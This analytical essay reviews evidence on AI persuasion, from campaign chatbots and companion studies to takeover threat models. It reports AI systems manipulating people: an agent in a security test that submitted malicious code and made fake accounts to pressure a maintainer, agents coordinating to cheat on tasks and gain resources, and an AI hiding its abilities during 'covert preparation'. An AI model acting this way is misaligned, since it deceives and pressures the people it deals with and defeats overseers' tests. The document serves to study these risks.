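One reply to the sceptics is that hardly any campaigns have tried AI persuasion yet. Convos, the company that supplied the Wisconsin chatbot, worked with ten campaigns in 2025. It hoped for more than 100 in 2026 and had reached about half that by July, according to NPR. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), published days before the midterms, describes campaigns as still experimenting. One of its examples is Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in West Virginia who is "personally pretty against AI" and called the choice to use it probably the most complicated decision of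 his campaign.

Campaigns have good reasons to hesitate to use chatbots with voters: a chatbot might give false information, or somebody might trick it into writing something horrific in the candidate's name. California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose in the first message that a voter is talking to a machine. Two executives at established texting companies told NPR that they objected to using chatbots this way. One considered it unethical, and the other thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

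Slow adoption made the midterms a poor test, but it also gives sceptics some support, because campaigns compete fiercely and would quickly adopt a tool that plainly won elections. However, a campaign would struggle to notice an advantage of a few tenths of a point, so it could neglect a useful tool or keep paying for a useless one.

A second reply is that influence may be going undetected because people aren't looking for it in ordinary chatbot conversations. Hundreds of millions of people choose to talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) studied such conversations by simulating users who asked five models for information or advice on subjects such as mental health, marketing and politics. They had one of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label the persuasive techniques in the answers.

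The models used at least one persuasion technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, although they were not instructed to persuade. They appealed to logic in 69% of replies and used framing, or presenting something in a particular light, in 34%. On Reddit, 63% of popular human answers to the same questions contained at least one technique.

These numbers are less alarming than they sound. The list of techniques is so broad that it includes giving a reason, citing a statistic and encouraging someone who is depressed, all of which a good adviser should do. The simulations by Poungpeth and colleagues also had no human users, so they could not measure whether anyone changed their mind. Their audit does show that the style of argument that won the contests, which relies heavily on logic and evidence, is close to how models usually answer. If a developer or a government slanted those answers, the inattention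 that makes campaign texts fail would not protect anyone.

Tadepalli's claim does not cover that possibility, because it explicitly excludes cases such as an AI in control of a platform. The possibility is also not evidence that hidden influence exists, since any null result is compatible with undetected persuasion. An operation that changed millions of minds would be difficult to conceal, but poor detection is a more convincing argument when there are few targets. A poll or a scale of audience reach would not detect someone using a chatbot to influence a few dozen officials.

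### A covert experiment on Reddit

In one case, AI persuasion looked stronger outside the laboratory. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. OpenAI used arguments of this kind in an internal test, where contractors rated the quality of what models wrote. GPT-4o scored at about the 78th percentile of the human comparison group. In 2025, researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum itself. According to Linch, these accounts were better at changing people's minds than 98% of real users. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

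If persuasive ability follows a bell curve, moving from the 78th percentile to the 98th is a gain of about 1.3 standard deviations. But part of that gap may come from how the two figures were measured. The contractors judged how good an argument was, whereas on the forum the people who had posted an opinion decided whether it had changed. The comparison groups also differed.

Lying may explain part of this result. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and a black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. No ethics committee would knowingly approve an experiment in which chatbots told participants such lies. Linch argues that this makes the episode a more realistic guide to harmful persuasion, because people who want to manipulate others will not follow research ethics either. The argument is sound, but nobody can tell how much the invented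 identities helped without comparing honest and dishonest accounts.

The forum episode is consistent with Simon's point about attention, because the forum's users had asked for counterarguments and were willing to read them, much like the participants in an experiment. It suggests that laboratory results can understate what a model will do when it is free to deceive people who are already listening, but it doesn't show how to get people to listen in the first place.

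### Linch's estimate

Linch weighed this evidence in October 2026 and placed current AI between the median human and the median professional in persuasive ability. Linch raised the estimate because of the experiments and a suspicion that researchers had not got the best out of the models, but lowered it because real-world effects seemed scarce. Linch gave more weight to a general impression of the world than to the experiments, "with moderate uncertainty".

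Much of the apparent conflict between the estimate and a chatbot that beats world champions comes from definitions. Linch's tiers cover skills beyond conversation, such as seizing attention, so a system that argues brilliantly but gets few people to answer counts as a mediocre persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues measured only what happens after someone has agreed to talk.

A more serious problem is that real-world impact depends on use as well as ability. Linch's method would therefore underrate any ability that few people yet use, and the evidence on adoption suggests that campaign chatbots were still little used in 2026. The method should become more reliable as use spreads.

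Campaigns could produce better evidence now. A campaign planning to have a chatbot text a million voters could withhold it from a random half and compare everyone in the two halves, including those who never replied. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30, researchers would need nearly 300,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.22 points. Surveying that many people would be expensive, but a campaign could instead choose at random which voting districts get the chatbot and compare the official vote counts. Repeating this at each election would show whether newer models get more replies, change more minds among those who reply, or both.

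## Arguments that far more capable persuaders would differ in kind

Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots beat expert debaters mainly by supplying more information faster, which is a familiar way to persuade people. Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* concludes from similar results that models persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments. Stafford sees nothing superhuman in this and thinks any disruption will come from the scale on which models can talk. People who expect a sharper break can accept this about present models but argue that a far more capable system could do things the tested chatbots have not done, such as running a campaign for months or pursuing aims of its own.

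### Jumps in ability and jumps in consequences

Persuasive ability jumps if a new system is much better at persuading people than earlier models would lead anyone to expect. The consequences of persuasion can jump even while ability rises smoothly. For example, a lobbyist who wins over four members of a nine-person board loses the vote, but a slightly better lobbyist wins over five and gets the decision. Today's measurements would be a poor guide to a new system's effect on people if ability had jumped. They could still be accurate if only the consequences had jumped, but forecasters would also have to know where the threshold was.

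Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world. One is social manipulation, which an AI could use to escape human control and win support. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. A system could cross that threshold with a small final improvement. Bostrom also describes how an AI's social ability could jump if it is very good at AI research and gives itself the skills it lacked. Persuasion tests on the earlier version might then not predict what the later version could do.

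The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a supercomputer's relation to humans with a human's relation to a mouse. Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant's, since an elephant has a much bigger brain than a mouse but does not control the mouse's life. This is a good reason not to infer influence from intelligence alone, but it doesn't show how much more influence a cleverer persuader would have.

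In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) argues that AI could well exceed the best human persuaders in the near future, and that this ability is key to many of the earliest routes to an AI takeover. Linch's central examples are systems substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, rather than "hypnosis machines". Linch now thinks it somewhat less likely that such systems will arrive before AI research is fully automated. If automated research comes first, Bostrom's route becomes more relevant, because persuasive ability might then improve faster than researchers could run experiments on people.

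### Plans that last for months

The argument from strategy has three premises.

1. The most effective human persuaders often run campaigns, in which early steps prepare later ones and different people play different parts.
2. Experiments on today's models mostly measure single conversations and reveal little about such campaigns.
3. A more capable system could plan over months and across thousands of people.

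If all three are true, the later system could rely on a mechanism that present experiments would have missed.

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested a small part of this ability. Theory of mind is the capacity to understand behaviour in terms of what people believe and want, and planning theory of mind is the use of that understanding to work out how to change someone's mind. In their game, a persuader tried to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Nine facts described the proposals' effects, and the target did not know four of them. Learning a particular two of those four would make the target choose the persuader's proposal, but learning all four would make it choose a different one. The persuader therefore had to reveal some facts and withhold others.

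The persuader could see what the target knew and valued in one version of the experiment, but had to find out by asking in the other. When the target was a program that responded only to relevant information, OpenAI's model o3 excelled in the first version but did no better than chance in the second, while human persuaders did moderately well in both. In two further experiments, the targets were people, who either played an assigned role or acted on their own views. Here o3 outperformed the human persuaders, and the difference was statistically significant when o3 could see the target's state of mind.

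Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade people through rhetoric without this kind of planning, so its success with human targets is not evidence that it could run a campaign. The humans could plan and still did worse than o3, which also suggests that planning adds less than one might expect in a short conversation. Planning might help far more in a campaign lasting months.

The chance-level score may also be out of date. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), an update on a book of that name, describes groups of AI agents that coordinated in the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. This differs from working out what a stranger wants, but researchers could easily rerun the game with newer models.

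Long plans also show how gradual improvement could produce an abrupt change. If a plan has 20 steps and all of them must work, then

chance of success = (chance that each step works)²⁰

A 20-step plan in which every step must succeed works about 1% of the time if each step has an 80% chance of success, and about 82% of the time if each has a 99% chance. A real planner can retry a failed step or change course, so the actual improvement would be less abrupt.

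A good reply to the strategy argument is that long campaigns are hard to learn. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes (2021) calculated that $100 million would pay for about 30 million ten-minute chats with human participants, which is plenty of feedback for training. A six-month campaign yields one result after six months, and many other events will have affected that result. Barnes therefore thought AI might become persuasive in short interactions several years before it could plan strategically over long periods. But a system might learn to plan in business or software and then apply the skill to people without needing millions of practice campaigns.

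### Relationships

Barnes thought the main limit on persuasion was a shortage of personal attention. Friends and partners probably influence people's views far more than strangers do, but their time is limited. AI could provide unlimited attention. In one of Barnes's scenarios, an AI companion forms an emotional bond with about half of its users within months and then affects their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. Burtell and Woodside also expected humanlike systems to become more persuasive through ongoing relationships with users.

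This argument requires that people become attached to AI, that attachment makes them easier to persuade, and that short experiments miss the effect. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), working with AISI, tested the first claim in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered the internal activity of a Meta model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

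At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But sadness at the end of the conversations, which the researchers call separation distress, was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones. Participants also felt less and less understood. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on this research, Gausen summed up the pattern as liking going down while wanting went up.

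Much of the rise in distress came in the last week, when the study was about to end, so it may partly reflect participants' approaching loss of daily access. Attachment was strongest with moderately relationship-seeking models and weaker with the most intense one. A more capable system therefore could not strengthen the bond simply by being warmer, though it might be better at finding the right level of warmth for each person. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was already more than a quarter of the way from their neutral setting to the warmest.

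Talking about emotional subjects instead of politics raised people's reliance on the AI by 8.6 points, while the model's warm, relationship-seeking behavior raised it by 2.7. Reliance here includes wanting to discuss problems with the AI and acting on its advice. A chatbot could therefore become an important adviser without being designed as a companion. Even in this trial, each person talked with the AI for less than three and a half hours, and the measures of attachment do not show whether attached people were easier to persuade.

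The nearest test of that is an experiment on romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals spend weeks or months building a friendship or romance before steering the victim into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers who had survived trafficking. In a division of about 300 people that the researchers mapped, 87% of staff found victims and built trust, and senior staff then took the money. The researchers argue that language models could readily take over finding victims and building trust.

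Gressel and colleagues had 22 people text two strangers for a week. Participants believed both were human, but one was a language model imitating human texting habits. They sent the model roughly 80% of their messages and trusted it more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human operator. Prada (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* that the request was to download an app, and that the model kept the conversation going, remembered details and showed interest in people, but used no extraordinary tactics.

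With so few participants, the gap in compliance amounts to about six people. Downloading an app is also a much smaller step than handing over one's savings. The experiment still shows that present models can build useful trust over several days. They did it by being attentive, as a patient human could, which suggests a difference in degree. The setting does change, because hardly any human persuader can give close attention to thousands of people every day for a year.

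Barnes estimated a 30% chance that a system like the companion would become possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and gave the same chance to a trusted assistant that filters a person's news. Barnes gave 15% to a system that half of people would trust above all other sources after being warned that it might lie. Barnes described these numbers as "very made-up".

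### Changing what people expect of one another

Persuasion experiments usually ask people what they think about a policy or a product. But people's actions also depend on what they expect others to do. Linch counts changing those expectations as persuasion, such as convincing a general that all the other generals support a coup.

Suppose that each of ten generals would join a coup only if they expected at least six of the others to join. If each expects five, none of them joins. If a persuader convinces each of them that six others will join, all ten do, and a claim that was false when made becomes true. Their opinions of the government have not changed, so an agreement scale would record no persuasive effect, even though the small change in expectations raised the number who joined from zero to ten.

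There is good evidence that people respond to what they think others believe. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people gave an obviously wrong answer about a third of the time after everyone else in the room had given it. A field experiment in Mexico, which Eric Arias published in 2019, tested a radio programme about violence against women. The programme changed attitudes when villagers heard it over public loudspeakers and knew their neighbours had heard it too, but not when people listened privately.

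A capable AI could have an unusual advantage in persuasion if many people learned about each other through it. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a politician's AI falsely claims that a longtime adviser is disloyal. The chief of staff has noticed the adviser's absences, a think tank has criticised the adviser's record, and constituents are writing in to complain. All these sources trace back to the same AI in some way.

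If one report multiplies the odds of a claim by 3, six independent reports multiply them by 3⁶, or 729, but six copies of the same report should multiply them only by 3. A politician who cannot tell that the reports share an origin could become almost certain of a claim with very little evidence behind it, without making any other mistake in reasoning.

These schemes are also fragile, because generals can telephone each other and the politician can talk to the adviser. In Asch's experiments, a single dissenter reduced conformity to between 5% and 10%, so a persuader may need to control nearly everything a person hears. Such control depends less on the system's intelligence than on how much communication passes through it. A mediocre system that summarised every official's messages could do more damage this way than a brilliant one that few people used.

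### A system that chooses its own goal

In the persuasion experiments, researchers set the goal. A system with its own aims could choose the goal, the target and the timing, and outsiders might not know it was trying to influence anyone. Bostrom describes a stage of "covert preparation", in which an AI forms a long-term plan and pretends to be nice until it can act openly.

If a system did this, good behaviour in tests would no longer be evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. It might hide its persuasive ability, so that measured persuasion fell while real ability rose. But having its own aims would not make a system better at persuading people, so this argument is about whether researchers can trust what they measure.

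Yudkowsky and colleagues point to a July 2026 incident in which an AI agent used social engineering, trying to manipulate people to get past security. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a security test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. When AISI replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks.

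The testers had given the model internet access and switched off its safeguards against hacking. The incident shows that a model may use manipulation as a means to an end. It is weaker evidence that a model would form a lasting goal of its own, because this one pressured the maintainer while doing an assigned task. The fake accounts also made it look as if several people agreed, which is a crude attempt to change what someone thinks others believe.

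A system that could plan strategically and had its own aims might not need persuasion much, because it could also hack, earn money or do research. Barnes regarded manipulation as just one tool for such a system, and guessed that the distinct threat from persuasion was perhaps a tenth as large as the threat from more standard alignment failures. Linch ranks persuasion much higher, as one of the most important capabilities to worry about. Part of the disagreement is about whether an AI would still need people's cooperation when it first became dangerous.

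### Undiscovered weaknesses in human thinking

Some people worry about what Linch calls cognitive exploits, inputs that hijack a person's thinking the way a software exploit hijacks a program. The argument depends on human minds having serious undiscovered weaknesses, and on a capable AI being able to find them and use them reliably through ordinary words, images or sounds.

Barnes offers some support for the first assumption. Brain damage, illness and drugs can make people completely certain of something absurd, such as that impostors have replaced their family, so conviction doesn't always depend on evidence. But these cases don't show that conversation can have the same effect, and Barnes thought it would be much harder to instil a chosen belief than one of these natural delusions. Barnes also suggested that beliefs about whom to trust might be easier to manipulate because they are close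 to natural delusions, and that this might be part of how cults work.

Evolution gives a reason to doubt that there are easy ways to exploit human psychology. Our ancestors gained by manipulating others and lost by being manipulated, so natural selection should have removed the most obvious weaknesses. Deliberate searches for such weaknesses have failed, and Barnes cites MKUltra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments, as an example. Earlier predictions of irresistible techniques also have a poor record.

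An AI could search for exploits more thoroughly than the CIA did. The reward model in the *Levers* study produced only a modest gain, which does not suggest that it found an exploit, but it could choose only between ordinary drafts. More surprisingly, Gausen reports that in games with 16,000 participants, AI systems were superhuman at getting people to reveal secret information, even though the players had an incentive not to share it with an AI. Some players may have mistaken the AI for a person, in which case it succeeded through deception rather than a new kind of influence.

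Even if an exploit for the human mind existed, it might not work on many people. An attack that works on one copy of a program usually works on the others because the copies are identical, but people differ in their brains, memories and languages. Of the proposed differences in kind, such an exploit would bring the clearest jump in ability, but it has the least evidence behind it.

### Persuading people with good deals

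Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that an AI could be superhumanly persuasive without exploiting people's hidden weaknesses or even being dishonest. The easiest way to get someone to do something is to find an action that is actually in their interests and show them why. A system that was extremely good at finding actions that benefited both itself and the other person could persuade a great many people this way. Manipulation could only add to that, so honest persuasion sets a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be.

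Binder's main example is Lyndon Johnson's time as Democratic leader in the US Senate, a post with little formal authority. Johnson learned what each senator wanted and arranged for senators to exchange committee seats, so that more of them sat on committees they valued. The senators knew they owed these seats to him and that future favours depended on keeping him happy. He gained great power even though many senators disliked and distrusted him.

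Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as potential trades. That allows up to 203 × 202 ÷ 2 = 20,503 swaps between two seats, not counting longer chains or trades that involve votes and campaign money. A computer could consider them all, which no senator could do. An AI that knew the wishes of millions of people could find deals that no human broker would notice.

These deals could leave everyone worse off even though each person gains by accepting. Suppose that an AI offers each of 1,000 people a deal worth 100 points to them, and that every accepted deal gives the AI a little more power, which leaves each of the 1,000 people 1 point worse off. Anyone who accepts gains 99 points from their own deal, whatever the others do. If everyone accepts, each person gains 100 points but loses 1,000, a net loss of 900. Refusing alone would not help, because the other 999 deals would still go ahead.

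Binder's lower bound requires the AI to learn what people want, although people often hide this when they bargain. Binder expects them to open up to a system known for solving problems. The attachment trial gives some support for this, since participants rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100 on average. The AI also needs something to trade, or a position between people who have it, as Johnson had through the leadership. Even then, mutual benefit cannot persuade someone to give up what they value more than anything on offer.

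The mechanism is as old as trade, so Binder's argument fits the continuity view of how people respond. The number of deals and the power one broker could accumulate would be different. Studies of flattery, false claims or emotional pressure would do little to help researchers anticipate such a system, because it might use none of these tactics.

### Vigilance and limited attention

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has made the most developed case against the fear of mass persuasion. His book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) argues that people are much less gullible than the usual stories suggest. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he gave an evolutionary explanation. Communication lasts only if both sides benefit on average, because listeners who regularly lost out would have evolved to stop listening. People can therefore be open because they are also vigilant,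 a combination Mercier calls open vigilance.

Mercier (2021) argues in *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* that people reject messages that clash with what they already believe unless the source has earned their trust or offers good arguments. This is a strong argument against the idea of cognitive exploits, and against the idea that a flood of propaganda from strangers would easily change people's minds. It is a much weaker argument against the idea that people could be persuaded by a companion that has spent a year earning their trust, or by a broker whose offers really are good.

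People also evolved to deal with other humans, not with AI. The interviewer compared this to diet, where instincts that once led people to healthy food now lead them to snacks designed by food scientists. Mercier replied that even overweight people usually miss their calorie target by only about 10%, and that people cope similarly well with bad information. He thinks they more often reject good information than accept bad information. This shows that vigilance still works reasonably well despite advertising and the internet, but humans did the persuading in both cases.

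Mercier's other main reply is that attention is scarce. Even if an AI wrote a more persuasive book than any human could, he said, "five people are going to read the book". He granted that personal conversation could be much more persuasive, and that the philosopher Peter Singer would convince many more readers if he could talk to each of them. But he doubted this could happen on a large scale, because people do not have the time. He also said he did not know much about language models.

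Later evidence only partly supports this reply. The low response to campaign texts supports it, but in the survey before the attachment trial, 33% of participants had willingly used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% did so daily. Mercier and Barnes agree that personal conversation is the scarce resource, but they differ on whether machines can supply it in a form that people want.

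A personalised argument may not spread beyond the person it was made for. Mercier pointed out that people often adopt a view from the media and pass it on to others. An argument tailored to one person may not convince anyone else. An AI could get round this by talking to everyone separately, but only if everyone was willing to talk to it.

### Rival persuaders

If one side has a very persuasive AI, others may have one too. Mercier expects honest journalists to benefit from the same tools as propagandists. Binder notes that competing AIs might offer people better deals, and that a loyal AI could compare offers for its user. These developments would limit what a single persuader could achieve, even if every persuader became far more capable.

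But competition may not stay even. Binder warns that a slightly better AI could find better trades, use the gains to improve its position and pull further ahead. In that case, a small lead in ability would produce a large jump in consequences. For a similar reason, *Superintelligence* defines superpowers relative to what others can do. A persuader that would dominate a world without rivals might achieve little among equals.

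Disagreement between AIs also helps only if the people listening use it well. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests that a politician who watches two trusted AIs contradict each other might learn which one is wrong, but might also distrust both, side with a favourite or dismiss the conflict as an ordinary mistake. The disagreement might also never arise, because the AIs cooperate or because the second never sees the first one's claims. A politician who became too suspicious could lose ground to competitors who kept following their AI's mostly excellent advice.

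Rival persuaders are least likely to help inside a private relationship, where only one persuader is present and opposing arguments may arrive months late. Researchers could test this by giving people a month with one AI companion, having it argue for a policy, and then having an equally capable AI they haven't used before argue against the policy. If the two arguments cancelled out, competition would offer some protection even against persuaders with a long head start. If the companion was usually more persuasive, people's choice of companion would matter more than the number of rivals.

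## Past forecasts about technologies of influence

People feared irresistible persuasion long before chatbots, and the poor record of those fears is a common reason for doubting the current ones. But the earlier forecasts failed for different reasons. One rested on invented data, while another overestimated the strength of a real effect.

### Propaganda and the voters of Erie County

Between the world wars, many commentators feared that newspapers, films and radio could implant opinions in a passive public. This view, which textbooks call the hypodermic needle theory, assumed that people were isolated individuals who would all react to a message in the same way. AURA Lab's *Hypodermic needle theory* explains that researchers disproved this assumption when they measured actual responses. People interpreted messages selectively, took cues from the groups they belonged to and often ignored persuasion.

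The best-known measurements come from the 1940 American presidential election. In *Erie County Study, 1940*, Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet recorded how voters in one Ohio county changed their intentions and what news media they used. They interviewed a cross-section of voters every month for six months and once more after the election, according to Lingua Franca's *Do the People Choose?*. They concluded that the campaign mostly reinforced existing preferences and converted few people. A similar study in Elmira, New York, in 1948 traced votes largely to family, religion and friends. Voters whose groups pulled them in different directions decided later and were less likely to vote. Researchers came to call this view "minimal effects".

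Lowery and De Fleur, in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, caution that results from one county in 1940 may not hold for mass communication in general. The researchers who studied the county also did not randomly assign voters to hear or miss the campaign, and both parties were campaigning. Even if each party's messages alone would have moved voters 5 points toward it, the net change could have been zero. Small effects in an election may therefore reflect evenly matched campaigns as well as voters who are hard to persuade.

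Lazarsfeld himself described when propaganda should work. The encyclopedia article *Paul Lazarsfeld* lists three conditions that he and the sociologist Robert Merton proposed:

- monopolisation: nobody supplies counter-propaganda
- canalisation: the message steers an established behaviour in a particular direction
- supplementation: face-to-face contact in local organisations reinforces the mass media

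A contested election does not meet the first condition. An AI companion could come close to meeting all three, because it talks to its user in private, can build on the user's habits and supplies the personal contact itself. The minimal effects found in Ohio are therefore little reason to expect minimal effects from an AI companion.

It is also unclear how badly the original forecast failed. AURA Lab notes that some historians consider the needle theory partly a straw man that critics built later and few early scholars had defended.

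### Popcorn and Coca-Cola

On 12 September 1957, the market researcher James Vicary told reporters about a test of subliminal advertising, which uses messages too brief or faint for people to notice. According to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*, Vicary said that a New Jersey cinema had flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" every five seconds during films over six weeks. Popcorn sales had supposedly risen by 58% and soda sales by 18%.

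Vicary never published the test in a scientific journal, and it had no control group, so hot weather or a popular film could have explained higher sales. Britain, Australia and the American National Association of Broadcasters banned subliminal advertising anyway. Within months, 41% of respondents in an American survey had heard of it. *A virtual social H‐bomb*, a historical paper on the controversy, describes many of the reactions as "fearful and wildly overblown".

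Researchers tried and failed to repeat the result. Five years later, Vicary called the experiment "a gimmick", according to Scientific American. *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?* (Ornes, 2008) quotes a milder admission that the amount of data was "too small to be meaningful". On either account, the alarm lacked sound evidence.

People kept believing in subliminal messages, and a 1991 experiment suggests why. Anthony Greenwald and colleagues gave 237 people cassettes of music with hidden messages meant to improve either memory or self-confidence, and deliberately mislabelled half of them. After five weeks of daily listening, the tapes had improved neither. But people who thought they had the self-confidence tape believed their confidence had improved, and people who thought they had the memory tape believed their memory had. Users' reports of improvement are therefore poor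 evidence that a technology of influence works.

Later experiments suggested that subliminal messages might work on people who already had a matching need. In one, more than 80% of thirsty participants chose Lipton Ice tea over mineral water after the tea's name flashed on a screen, compared with 30% of thirsty participants not shown the name. In the Scientific American article, a researcher who worked on these experiments writes that only thirsty people reacted. But about half of the people who weren't thirsty also chose the tea after the flashes, compared with 20% without them. The same researchers later narrowed the claim to thirsty people who liked the brand but did not drink it regularly.

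In *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?*, Huestegge tried to replicate the thirst result. A first experiment with 230 people hinted at an effect, but a second with 146 people, all made as thirsty as possible, found none. *Who does Red Bull give wings to?* (Bustin, Jones and colleagues, 2015) cites a meta-analysis that put the average correlation between subliminal messages and people's choices at about 0.06. At that size, the messages would account for less than 0.4% of the variation in choices (0.06 squared is 0.0036). Replicability-Index's *Priming Automatic Behaviors* (2026) concludes that unnoticed words and images do not reliably change everyday behaviour such as eating or studying.

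Vicary's forecast failed because he extrapolated from an effect he had not shown to exist. The evidence on chatbots is much better, since several teams have found in large randomised experiments that conversations with them shift opinions.

### Filter bubbles and personality targeting

In 2001 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned that people could use the internet to shut out opposing views. Ten years later the activist Eli Pariser used the term "filter bubble" for a version in which algorithms do this for them. Both reasoned mainly from what personalised media made possible. People do see a great deal of agreeable content, but field experiments that changed social media feeds have mostly found small political effects or none. Sunstein and Pariser identified a real pattern of exposure but overestimated its effect on opinions, at least over the months that researchers could observe.

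Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, mostly without their knowledge, and advertised that it could tailor political messages to voters' personalities. It worked for Donald Trump's campaign in 2016. When the data harvesting became a scandal in 2018, some commentators credited the company with swinging the election, but the main evidence for its influence was its own marketing. Britain's data protection regulator concluded in 2020 that it had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available technology. No published experiment measured whether its advertisements changed votes, and research on finely targeted advertising has found modest effects at best.

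The idea had limited scientific support. Bustin and colleagues had suggested that advertisers could match hidden messages to personality traits, which software could infer from Facebook profiles. Their experiment flashed "Red Bull" or a scrambled version at 140 people online. On a 7-point scale, those exposed to the real name rated their likelihood of ordering the drink at 3.41, compared with 2.57 in the control group, and the effect was about twice as strong among thrill-seekers. But the researchers could not control how long the words stayed on each person's screen, and they measured intentions instead of purchases. Even if the results are accurate, the match with personality only raised the share of variation that the message explained from 3% to 6%.

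Personalisation has also added little to chatbots' persuasiveness so far. Cambridge Analytica's record is a good reason to doubt that a personality profile lets anyone control voters. It is much weaker evidence about a system that learns what someone cares about through months of conversation, because people could not converse with the company's advertisements.

### Why the alarms recur

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She compared their habit to that of an alcoholic. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, uses this example to show how closely old worries about radio resemble current ones about smartphones and social media.

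Orben describes a cycle with four stages. A society becomes worried about a new technology, often because its spread coincides with another troubling change. Politicians take up the worry and leave scientists to find answers. The scientists start almost from scratch, because they have no theory that carries over from earlier technologies. Before they can give useful advice, a newer technology attracts attention and the cycle starts again.

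In the third stage, research on one technology fails to carry over to the next. Researchers asked much the same questions about addiction and violence for radio, comic books, television and video games. They usually began with the effect of the whole technology on all children, and separated kinds of content and kinds of children only later. Orben recommends starting with a specific use that sets a technology apart, in a specific group of people and over a stated period. For chatbots, that would favour studying particular features, such as memory of past conversations, over "the effect of AI". Findings about a feature could still be useful when a new product included it.

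This history supports scepticism about AI persuasion less than it seems to. According to Orben, most panics end because a newer technology displaces the old worry, so fading concern about radio doesn't show what effect radio had. Orben also expects that genuinely harmful technologies will arrive in time, even if nobody has invented them yet, and wants faster research so that people can spot them.

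Comic books come closer to a real test. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed them for children's maladjustment, and his work helped bring about laws restricting them. Adolescent aggression remained a major problem afterwards, which suggests that comics were not its main cause, although other changes in society could have hidden a small benefit from the laws.

### Early rules for persuasive software

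Some early writers on persuasive technology made no dramatic forecasts. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander (1999), in *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology*, expected only that it would soon be commonplace, which was right. They distinguished passive media such as billboards, which carry a person's message, from active technologies that respond to the person they are trying to persuade. They then proposed eight principles for designers, which in shortened form are:

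1. Never aim for an outcome that would be unethical without the technology.
2. Never act from motives that would be unethical in ordinary persuasion.
3. Take responsibility for every reasonably predictable outcome.
4. Respect users' privacy at least as much as your own.
5. Closely scrutinise any technology that passes personal information to a third party.
6. Disclose your motives, methods and intended outcomes, unless this would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal.
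7. Never misinform people in order to persuade them.
8. Never try to persuade people of something you would not consent to be persuaded of yourself.

The first two principles apply however capable a system is, because they concern the designers' aims. But they are of limited help when nobody intended the influence. For example, a company with decent motives may train a chatbot on user ratings and still end up with one that flatters users.

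The third principle covers that case, and research makes it more demanding. After Williams and colleagues showed that training on approval can teach a model to single out susceptible users, developers could no longer call such behaviour unforeseeable. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander also hold the people who create and buy a persuasive machine responsible for what it does, because the machine is not a moral agent. That rule still works even if a model finds tactics its developer never thought of.

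The privacy principles have held up less well. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander saw "little sister" technologies, which keep information between the machine and its user, as less of a threat to privacy than "big brother" ones, which report to somebody else. An AI companion can share nothing with anyone else and still use what a person confides to influence that person. Their invented example of a bad design, a doll that tells children its secrets so that they will reveal theirs, comes close to this problem, but the danger in it was that parents could search the recordings.

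Disclosure is harder than it was in 1999, because the developers of a trained model may not know what methods it uses. Disclosure may also do little good, since a warning and labels on sponsored books did not clearly reduce the chatbot's influence in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues. The ban on misinformation is still necessary but not sufficient, because a chatbot told to use only accurate arguments raised belief in conspiracy theories.

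The last principle, which they call the golden rule, depends on what designers would accept for themselves. It would rule out most fraud but might permit flattery, because many people enjoy being flattered and a designer could honestly consent to it.

### Acting before the evidence is in

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma about when to regulate a technology. Rules written in advance may miss the eventual problem, but waiting until the technology's effects are visible may be too late, because by then the rest of society has adapted to it and control has become "very difficult, expensive and slow" (quoted in Orben).

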